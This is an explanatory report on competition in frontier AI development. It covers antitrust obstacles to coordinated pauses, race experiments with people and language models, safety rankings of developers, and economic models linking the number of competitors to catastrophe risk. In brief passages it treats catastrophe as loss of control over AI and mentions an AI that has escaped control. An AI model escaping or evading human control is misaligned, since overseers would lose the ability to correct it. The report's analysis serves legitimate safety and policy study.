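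The washing machine case is probably the most encouraging precedent for an AI pause, because competitors jointly withdrew products and the Commission counted benefits to people who hadn't bought them. But the savings on electricity and pollution were fairly easy to estimate, while nobody can measure how far a pause would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. In addition, under guidelines from 2023, benefits to society count only if the affected customers are among those who benefit.

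Europe's top competition official seems unlikely to welcome a pause. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* covers remarks from September 2026, in which the official also raised the need to regulate AI companies. The idea that competition reduces risk conflicts with the racing models, in which more competitors usually mean more danger, but it fits the view that customers will leave developers whose products they can't trust.

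### Guidance, exemptions and mandates

American developers know less about what they can legally do together than they did a few years ago. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), they were still working on the update in July 2026.

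Several organizations used the inquiry to ask for more legal protection for AI safety work. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, asked the agencies to give companies more certainty about collaboration such as joint standards and safety tests. Felstead wants the new guidelines to say when courts should consider the benefits of a pause instead of treating the pause as illegal per se.

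In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow down AI. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that almost none wanted Congress to create an exemption, and that the most common preference was for guidance from the antitrust agencies. A company can already ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The letter wouldn't stop consumers or states from suing.

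One panelist thought an industry standards body could deal with safety under existing law. Another warned that companies have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. A third objected to weighing lost competition against safety at all, partly because of the engineers' case and partly because officials might then excuse other agreements for political reasons.

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that several existing legal routes give developers more room for joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests. This is more plausible for shared testing than for an agreement to stop training.

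Others want a safe harbor, a law that protects specified conduct as long as companies meet its conditions. In March 2026 Felstead suggested in Lawfare, a legal publication, that Congress could copy the existing antitrust exemption for sharing information about cybersecurity threats. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. A narrow safe harbor could protect warnings about a dangerous capability without allowing companies to discuss prices or release dates. It wouldn't protect a full pause unless it also covered agreements to stop work.

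AI companies have asked for more than that, approaching Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they too want a way to structure safety talks.

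FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity because they wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But the two requests are compatible, because a company that would prefer a law for everyone might reasonably want permission to cooperate until Congress passes one. The scope of the exemption is better grounds for suspicion, since a company interested only in safety should be content with a narrow one.

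A law requiring a pause would largely remove the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its competitors. It would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement, at least within the country that passed it. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but saw no sign in June 2026 that such a law was close.

It wouldn't satisfy Andreessen and Horowitz, who worry most about large companies writing the law. The Supreme Court made that easier when it ruled in the coal case that companies can jointly lobby officials without breaking antitrust law, even if they intend to eliminate competition. If large developers persuaded Congress to pass a pausing law that favored them, small developers would have to fight it politically, because antitrust law would give them little help.

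## Does being behind or small make a developer less careful?

Some people expect safety to suffer most at firms that are behind or short of money, while others expect it to suffer at firms with a lead to protect. Researchers have tested part of this disagreement by asking people, and later language models, to play the role of AI companies. The conduct of real companies is more relevant but harder to interpret, because the firms that are behind are often also smaller.

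### A race for two pounds

The most direct test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026. They recruited people online, paired them up and told each pair that they ran competing technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward by one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it forward by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did:

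| Player's payment for the round | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of a setback.

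Over nine rounds at a maximum risk of 60%, players who never changed their minds would expect these totals:

| Player's expected total | Rival always plays Safe | Rival always plays Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player always plays Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Player always plays Unsafe** | 48.6 | 27.2 |

This is an assurance game, since each player does best by matching the other. But real players could mix the two moves, and a single Unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe. That move would add only 6.7 percentage points to the risk of a setback and raise the player's expected total from 59 to about 103. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, one Unsafe move in nine rounds carried a risk of only 10%.

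That may be why the maximum risk made so little difference. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when it was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The data didn't support Domingos and Han's prediction that players would be more cautious at 90% than at 60%, or their prediction that players' taste for gambling would affect how often they chose Unsafe.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. For a player who had just played Safe and would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next, seeing the rival play Unsafe raised that chance to about 65%.

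Position mattered less, and its effect depended on what had just happened. Domingos and Han don't give a single rate for players who were behind, but their estimates imply the following chances of choosing Unsafe, for a player who would do so half the time if the race were level:

| What happened in the previous round | One step behind | One step ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both played Safe | 57% | 43% |
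| Only the rival played Unsafe | 52% | 48% |
| Only the player played Unsafe | 46% | 54% |
| Both played Unsafe | 45% | 55% |

A player falls one step behind when the rival has played Unsafe in two more rounds than they have. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were one step behind took more risks than players who were ahead, as the paper's title suggests. But among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to play it again. Rounds in which both played Safe were a minority, because players chose Unsafe most of the time. When Domingos and Han estimated one average effect of position across all situations, it was close to zero, with players who were ahead taking slightly more risks.

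The evidence for the first row is also thin. The effect barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048). It missed significance when the researchers left out each player's first move (*p* = 0.113), and narrowly missed it in the type of analysis they had planned in advance (*p* = 0.064). The researchers call their findings about position exploratory, meaning the findings came from searching the data after the original predictions had failed.

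The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to choose Unsafe. A loser could not suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect its higher payments at no risk. Like Armstrong and colleagues' model, the game leaves out accidents caused by developers that come second.

A game with a £2 prize can show how people respond to incentives, so the copying is fairly believable. Domingos and Han also note that people behave similarly in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. But a setback cost a winner little more than £2 and harmed nobody else, so the game had no hazard externality. The players had no employees, regulators or reputation to think about, and they couldn't talk to each other.

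The game also can't test the effect of size or funding, because both players started level, competed for the same prize and had the same amount to lose. It would be hard to use the game to represent a small company with a large lead or a rich company that has fallen behind.

### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, published *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which seven language models played the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time, compared with 56% for people.

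The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using two of the OpenAI models. In some of these they added a description of the company's executive as cautious or as willing to take risks. The share of Unsafe moves depended on position as follows:

| Model and description | Leading or tied for the lead | In the middle | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 20% | 30% | 33% |
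| GPT-5-nano, most cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-nano, most willing to take risks | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 84% | 85% | 87% |

Without a description, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but with a description of a risk-taking executive, it took more risks when it was ahead. Position hardly affected GPT-5.4-nano.

Pham and colleagues think the reversal probably comes from how players get ahead. Suppose one player always plays Unsafe and another always plays Safe. After the first round, the Unsafe player always leads, so leaders appear reckless and followers appear careful, although neither player pays attention to position. The same problem affects the experiment with people, where winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. It may also affect comparisons of real companies, since a developer that skips tests may be ahead because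 it skips them.

The description of the executive had a much larger effect than position did. Replacing the most cautious description with the most risk-tolerant one raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. But in people, willingness to gamble, measured before the race, had almost no connection with how they played. An instruction to a model isn't the same as a chief executive's values, so the models' results are weak evidence that management matters more than competitive position.

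The models may not have understood the race either. The researchers tested this on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may have done better, but their choices are better evidence of how these models respond to these prompts than of how companies behave.

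### When some developers have more connections

Computer simulations can include inequality that the experiments leave out. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates up to about a thousand developers racing against their neighbors in a network. Each developer has one of two strategies, always playing safe or always playing unsafe. From time to time, a developer compares its total winnings with a neighbor's and is likely to copy the neighbor's strategy if the neighbor has done better.

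Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones, but lose everything with probability *p*. In a short race, the final prize, *B*, matters far more than earnings along the way. Two safe developers get *B* ÷ 2 each. Two unsafe developers finish sooner, so over the same period each can expect

(1 − *p*) × *s* × *B* ÷ 2.

Both are therefore better off safe when *p* > 1 − 1 ÷ *s*. However, an unsafe developer that meets a safe one wins the whole prize, so playing unsafe can still be tempting. If a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it does better to play safe only when

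*p* > 1 − 1 ÷ (3 × *s*).

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between them, all developers would be better off if they all developed safely, but unsafe development takes over when every developer races every other.

When Cimpeanu and colleagues then gave a few developers, called hubs, many more connections than the rest, unsafe development became much less common in short races. This is probably because neighbors copy a successful hub. An unsafe hub is soon surrounded by unsafe rivals, so it wins less, while a safe hub shares a prize with each of its safe neighbors.

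Dividing each developer's winnings by its number of connections nearly eliminated the result. So hubs help only if competing in more races makes them richer overall. In very long races, where earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, hubs preferred speed, even when safety would have been better for everyone.

In those long races, forcing the single best-connected developer to play safe was usually enough to make the whole population safe. This suggests that a prominent company could influence many others by setting an example. But frontier AI has perhaps a dozen serious competitors, and the simulated developers can't respond to a rival's last move, although doing so was the strongest pattern in the experiment with people. The model also measures size by connections rather than money, so Safe Superintelligence, which has no product, would have few connections and count as small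 despite its funding.

### How real developers compare

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of developers' safety practices. The institute, which also funded Han's research on AI races, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. The overall score, from 0 to 4.3, is the average of scores in six areas. These include current harms, which covers performance on safety tests, privacy, accidents and military use, and information sharing, which covers what companies disclose.

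The size categories in the table below are approximate. Large developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars or belong to a company with other big businesses. Mid-sized developers are smaller independent firms with established products, and small ones are startups with little or no revenue.

| Size | Developer | Position in mid-2026 | Overall score | Current harms | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
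| Large | Anthropic | At the front | 2.66 | B− | B+ |
| Large | OpenAI | At the front | 2.28 | C | B− |
| Large | Google DeepMind | At the front | 2.01 | C | B− |
| Large | Meta | Behind | 1.32 | D− | D+ |
| Large | Alibaba Cloud | Behind | 0.87 | C− | D |
| Large | xAI (owned by SpaceX) | Behind | 0.65 | F | D |
| Mid-sized | Z.ai | Behind | 0.88 | C− | D |
| Mid-sized | DeepSeek | Behind | 0.47 | D− | D− |
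| Mid-sized | Mistral | Behind | 0.33 | F | D− |
| Small | Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Magic | Behind or unknown | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |

Large developers at the front average 2.32, large developers that are behind average 0.95, and mid-sized developers, all of which are behind, average 0.56. The gap between front and behind among large developers is 1.37 points, while the gap between large and mid-sized developers that are behind is only 0.39. Position seems to matter more than size, although nine companies are far too few to be sure. The index also has no mid-sized or small company at the front, which would be the most useful comparison.

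Changes in scores over time also suggest that money isn't the explanation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave xAI 1.17, so its score fell by almost half in about six months. During that time, SpaceX bought xAI, so xAI had a much richer owner but Elon Musk stayed in charge. Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 over the same period.

But these scores measure disclosure more directly than safety. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company that does little on safety from one that publishes little. It sent every company a questionnaire, and the five that answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) received the five highest scores. For the first time, xAI did not answer, which may explain part of its fall.

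Any comparison of documents puts small firms at a disadvantage. The questionnaire had 35 questions, and a startup with a few dozen employees may have nobody assigned to answer them or to write a safety policy. On current harms, where scores depend less on paperwork, Z.ai scores better than Meta, and DeepSeek scores the same as Meta.

A second comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), looked only at published policies. It scored 12 companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a mid-sized Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Even the best policy was much further from a full score than from the worst policy.

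Small companies can write detailed safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers whose policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. One of the nine is Magic, a startup that builds coding models. Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, has a safety policy but isn't among the nine.

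A written threshold may not change what a company does. xAI's policy has thresholds too, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting them to release decisions. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research showing that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models' weights from theft.

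Tests of how models behave avoid some of these problems. A tracker described in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) found large differences in how safely leading models act as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Many smaller developers publish their weights, which may make them look less careful as a group. But large companies such as Meta and Alibaba have also published weights, so openness should be considered separately from size.

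### Leaders that loosened their promises

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. This suggests that being behind or short of money is not the main cause of carelessness. If it were, these leading developers should have kept their promises best. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the retreat as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

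Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It dropped this promise in a new version in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

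Anthropic was near the front at the time and had just raised $30 billion, so being behind or short of money can't explain its decision. The decision fits the view that a company with a valuable position will not risk losing it, and also the assurance game, in which no firm wants to slow down alone.

Time also reported that Anthropic would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under this policy, the company's position does affect how careful it is, because a clear lead would give it a reason to slow down and falling behind would remove that reason. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can take more safety precautions when its lead is longer.

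OpenAI adopted a different kind of exception in April 2025, when it was also a leading developer. Its updated Preparedness Framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, to announce any adjustment, to check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

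Suppose a safeguard would stop 100 people from using OpenAI's model to plan an attack. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguard, 80 of them might use that one instead, and OpenAI's safeguard would stop only 20. The safeguard would then do a fifth as much good, while causing the same delays and annoying customers just as much.

Other developers could reason in the same way. They would then weaken their safeguards in response to the least careful developer with a capable model, much as players in the experiment copied a rival's Unsafe move. A reckless developer that is slightly behind could therefore do more damage than its own models cause. OpenAI's conditions limit this risk, but the company itself judges whether it has met them. It has sometimes been careful without waiting for its rivals, and twice paused some of its own training in 2026.

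It would be unfair to judge developers only by the promises they break, because a company that softens a strong promise may still be more careful than one that never promised anything. Mistral and DeepSeek, for example, have no published safety framework, so they had no pause pledge to weaken.

### A follower that gave up some capability

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of open-weight models, is smaller than the leading American companies and behind them. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

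A developer that cared only about catching up would not have done this. Moonshot also had a practical reason to act during training, because it planned to publish the model's weights. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor its customers and block dangerous requests, but the developer of an open-weight model loses that control once people download it.

The sacrifice was fairly small, though. The previous model had scored 33% on the same test, so the new one was still far more capable of hacking. Most customers don't buy a model to attack computer systems, so Moonshot may have lost few sales. Someone with enough skill could also train the published model on the missing material.

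Neither safety comparison would reveal this decision, because the Future of Life Institute didn't grade Moonshot and the decision concerned a single model rather than a policy. If other small developers take similar steps without publishing a framework, rankings based on documents will underestimate how careful they are.

### Separating size, position and values

The existing comparisons can't separate three explanations for why a company is careful: its resources, its place in the race and the values of the people who run it. Anthropic has the highest score on the index, but it is rich, near the front and run by people who founded it because they were worried about AI. Mistral is smaller and behind, and its leaders play down extreme risks.

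Data on individual model releases would be more useful than data on companies. If nine developers each released four major models a year, two years would provide 72 cases. For each one, researchers would need to know how long the developer tested the model before release, which planned tests it skipped, how much computing power it used for safety and what went wrong afterwards. They would also need to know how the developer ranked on capability tests at the time and how many months its cash would last. Developers keep most of this private, so an outside auditor would probably have to collect it.

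Researchers could then look for events that changed one factor and left the others mostly unchanged. For example, a rival's surprise release changes a company's position overnight but not its finances or management, as the release of ChatGPT did for Google. If companies usually spent less time on testing after such releases, the change in position would be the likely cause.

A large investment, by contrast, gives a developer more to lose. Nvidia's money will give Safe Superintelligence far more computing power without changing who runs it. If the judgment-proof argument is right, a company takes more care when it has more assets to lose, so its testing should become more thorough after an investment like this one. The studies of polluting firms relied on the same kind of before-and-after comparison.

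The effect of a leader's values is the hardest to isolate, because companies often change chief executives when they are already in trouble. Departures for health or family reasons would be better evidence, as would cases where the same person runs two developers with different amounts of money. There may never be enough cases of either kind for a reliable estimate.

A better experiment could separate position from resources. Researchers could choose at random which player starts two steps ahead, so that being in front no longer depends on having played Unsafe. They could also give some randomly chosen players money that they would lose in a setback. If players with less to lose took more risks wherever they started, that would support the judgment-proof argument. If players who started behind took more risks regardless of how much they had to lose, that would show that position matters in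 its own right. To include harm to others, researchers could make a setback cost the rival money too, even when the player who caused it had lost the race.

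## Do more developers mean a faster and more dangerous race?

The danger might depend on how many developers there are, even if all of them were equally careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually made the race more dangerous, which suggests two or three developers would be safer than ten. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has calculated how much competition might speed up development in a scenario where AI increasingly does its own research.

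### A race through the takeoff period

The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls this the takeoff period and counts only the danger that arises during it.

Three identical developers each choose a research share, the part of their computing power they use to make models more capable. They use 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Each developer's research share stays constant while its total computing power doubles every six months.

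Danger comes both from using a powerful model and from training a stronger one whose behavior nobody yet knows. A year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Moving slowly gives this research more time, but it also prolongs the danger from using each model. If developers learned nothing from safety research, they would have no reason to slow down.

A catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three. If they avoid one, each keeps its existing business, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times as much as each business. A developer's payoff is

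chance of no catastrophe × discount for delay × (business + chance of winning × prize).

Arriving first makes a developer more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

### Why racing developers refuse to wait

Each developer compares the cost of another month of delay with the hazard it would remove. For small amounts, a hazard of 1% is close to a 1% chance of catastrophe. If all three slowed down together, they would lose only a month's interest on their profits, or 0.25%, so they would accept any month of delay that removed at least that much hazard.

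A developer that decides alone is harder to persuade to delay, partly because of the hazard externality. Its delay removes only a third as much hazard as a delay by all three developers. Its two rivals benefit from that reduction as much as it does, but it ignores their benefit.

Competition for the prize makes a developer even less willing to wait. A month's delay lowers its chance of winning, which reduces its expected payoff by 2.5%. The three developers as a group lose nothing this way, because one of them will win the prize however slowly they all move.

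With *N* developers, a discount rate of *r* and a contest cost of *c*, a developer waits only if a month's delay by all of them would remove a hazard of at least

*N* × (*r* + *c*).

For three developers this is 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%), or about 8.3%, which is 33 times what the group would require. Gan then removes the two forces from the model one at a time. Removing the contest makes the winner of the prize random, and removing the externality makes each developer count all the hazard its own research adds.

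| Version of the model | Hazard a month's delay must remove | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing, with both forces | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule, the single research share that would be best for the three developers together, lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. The contest's share of that reduction depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the total reduction. If Gan removes the externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average share over the two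 orders is 65%.

The order of removal matters because the externality multiplies the contest's effect. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the benefit of waiting needs three times as strong a reason to wait, however much it stands to lose by waiting. The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. With a full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction when removed first and 20% when removed second, an average of 44%.

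### What the numbers assume

None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and works out how strong the contest must be for that to be their best choice. The model therefore can't show that developers will race this fast.

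Spending half of their computing power on research can also be developers' best choice in only some scenarios. If the full-speed risk were below about 12%, they would spend more than half even without a contest. If the takeoff period lasted less than about 13 months, spending half would not be their best choice, however strong the contest.

The common rule is also extreme, because a research share of 0.06% is close to a halt, and few governments or investors would accept almost six years of it. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than a year, the best research share would be 7.7% and the risk would still be 47%. These figures are probably a fairer guide to what a politically possible rule might achieve under Gan's assumptions.

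Because the developers in the model are identical, it can show what happens when their number changes, but not whether a startup or a threatened incumbent adds more danger.

### One more competitor

Another competitor reduces the share of the total damage that each developer counts as its own, and provides one more rival to take the prize from. Both effects make each developer less willing to wait:

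| Developers | Hazard a month's delay must remove | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Four developers already put everything except the 5% for safety into research, so adding a fifth developer can't make them go any faster. By the same formula, a single developer would move as slowly as three developers under the common rule.

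This table assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on how many developers there are. That helps isolate the developers' incentives but is unrealistic, since a fourth company training powerful models is one more place where something could go wrong. Gan therefore also considers a case where each developer adds the same amount of danger at a given speed.

In that case, a month's delay must remove a hazard of 7.5% with two developers, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Beyond three, each developer slows down slightly as more join, because its chance of winning is smaller and the prize makes up less of what it expects to earn. But a fourth developer adds a third more sources of danger, so each would have to cut its own hazard by a quarter to keep the total unchanged, and the slowdown cuts it by less than that. In every case Gan calculated, from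 one developer to five, the total risk rises with the number of developers.

How much a head start helps can matter as much as the number of developers. If a head start affected the odds half as strongly, three developers would choose a research share of 8% and face a 49% risk, slightly lower than the risk two developers face in the original contest.

### Splitting one pool of resources

In Gan's model, a new developer brings its own computing power, as Meta and SpaceX did. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, and each firm splits its share between speed and safety. Dividing the pool among more firms shifts resources toward speed and raises the risk of disaster. Their model better describes breaking up a company, or new firms competing for a limited supply of chips. In both models, more competitors increase the danger, whether new firms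 bring their own resources or draw on a fixed pool.

In this second model, giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but it doesn't always make it more dangerous. When few firms compete, they may put enough of the extra resources into safety to reduce the risk. Dziuda, one of the three economists, suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, according to UChicago Harris (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz would probably see this as regulatory capture.

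Another developer could also make the race safer if it had different aims. The economists find that a government project designed to put safety before speed could encourage private firms to be more careful. The harm from extra competitors therefore comes both from their number and from their wanting the same prize.

### One cautious developer

Developers reluctant to slow down alone often say that doing so would achieve little, and Gan's model mostly supports this claim. If one of the three adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The cautious developer's own chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%.

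A small slowdown by one developer might even make its rivals speed up. With three developers, rivals slow down in response if the prize is worth more than three times each existing business, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's example, the prize is worth exactly three times each business, so a small slowdown has no effect on rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, competitors should slow down too if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, and UChicago Harris reports that this can leave every firm better off.

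A voluntary promise by all three developers would also fail in Gan's model, because each could gain by breaking it. But Gan's developers choose a research share once and keep it, so they can't watch each other and retaliate. The ability to do both made cooperation possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing.

### Safer work at the same speed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, requires safety audits but doesn't limit how fast developers move. In Gan's model, the accord leaves the race unchanged because each developer still gains as much by speeding up as it did before.

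Audits could still reduce the danger by improving safety work, though developers would use some of the improvement to go faster. Suppose audits made safety research 25% more productive. If developers kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But each month of delay would now remove less hazard, so developers would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk would fall only to 66%.

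Raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% would help more, reducing the risk to 54%. With the same safety share under a common rule, the risk would be 4%. If they race, the developers put all their remaining computing power into research and leave none for customers, which is possible because Gan's model includes no income from customers during the takeoff period. Real developers would have to keep serving customers to pay their bills, so Gan may exaggerate how much safety work would speed up the race.

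### If everyone published everything

Gan finds that if all developers immediately published every discovery about capability, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule.

Publication would also remove the hazard externality. Suppose three developers share their findings, and extra research by all three would end the takeoff period a month earlier. If only one does the extra research, the shared findings let everyone finish a third of a month earlier, and everyone faces a third of the added hazard. That developer receives the same fraction of the benefit as of the danger, so it weighs them as the group would.

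Current open-weight releases are very different from this. Moonshot publishes a model after training it and can keep other research private. Even a short delay before publication gives the publisher a head start, which restores part of the contest. Foreign developers could also use the findings without publishing their own.

The biggest omission is misuse, because Gan treats the catastrophe as a loss of control over AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of research on how far such models are behind, describes an experiment in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Publishing every discovery might end the race between developers but still increase the danger, because it would make models like this easier for others to build.

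### When competition makes products safer

Competition for customers can have the opposite effect from competition for a prize. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider whose customers are competing companies, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can train the chatbot further to prevent such mistakes.

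An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and takes business from its rivals. The rivals' losses cancel out part of its gain, so the industry gains less than the agency does. For five agencies whose services are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that an agency gains 3.7 times as much from reducing its accident costs as the industry does. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than would maximize their combined profits.

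The provider may spend too little on safety training because it collects only part of what the training is worth. The training benefits every agency, but the provider negotiates a fee with each one separately. Each agency also earns less profit when there are more of them, which can reduce what it spends on safety. Competition can therefore raise safety spending above the level that is best for industry profits, but still leave it lower than it would be with fewer agencies.

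In this model, the useful competition is among the companies that use AI. Tsoy also sketches a version with several AI providers, in which the providers charge lower fees but invest the same amount in safety. The results therefore give no reason to expect more frontier developers to make AI safer.

Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. Trout thinks competition for customers does little to reduce these risks. As evidence that developers neglect them, he cites the growing number of reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. More competition could improve the chatbots people use every day while also speeding up the race to build dangerous ones.

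Competition can also make developers too cautious. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can release an AI system immediately or test it privately first. If one firm releases its system, everyone learns whether that system is safe. When the two systems are similar and private tests are unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk, even if it would have been best for them if both had released early.

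Similar systems can also make a race to the bottom more likely. Being first is most valuable when both systems turn out to be safe, because the leader then keeps customers whom the rival could otherwise have won, and two similar systems are more likely to both be safe. But the three economists assume that firms can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more harm, and firms can't do that with a model that anyone has downloaded or an AI that has escaped control.

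### The costs of having only a few developers

If banks and hospitals all relied on a few AI systems, one flaw could disrupt them all at once. More developers would reduce this danger only if their models failed in different ways. Choi and colleagues note that many AI systems are already adaptations of the same few models and may inherit their faults.

A small group of developers could also become hard to challenge. More users provide more data for improving a model, and a developer with better AI can use it to build the next version faster. Customers whose AI assistants have learned their habits would find it hard to switch. The developer could then raise its prices. Trout also quotes a warning that a company with a decisive advantage could turn its economic dominance into political control.

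When AI development is concentrated in fewer companies, fewer people are also able to check a developer's work. OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models in 2025 because both had the necessary staff and equipment. A single leading developer would have no peer to test its models, though governments and independent testers could do some of the work.

This weakens the case for a monopoly in Gan's model. The single developer moves slowly because it knows how dangerous its work is and wants to protect its own business. If its managers underestimated the danger, they would move too fast, and there would be no informed competitor to contradict them. Even a well-informed monopolist would ignore the harm to everyone else.

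### Is the industry concentrating?

The cost of computing might reduce the number of frontier developers even without a policy to limit them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that operate the largest data centers, has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts only four substantial providers of closed models, whose weights are private.

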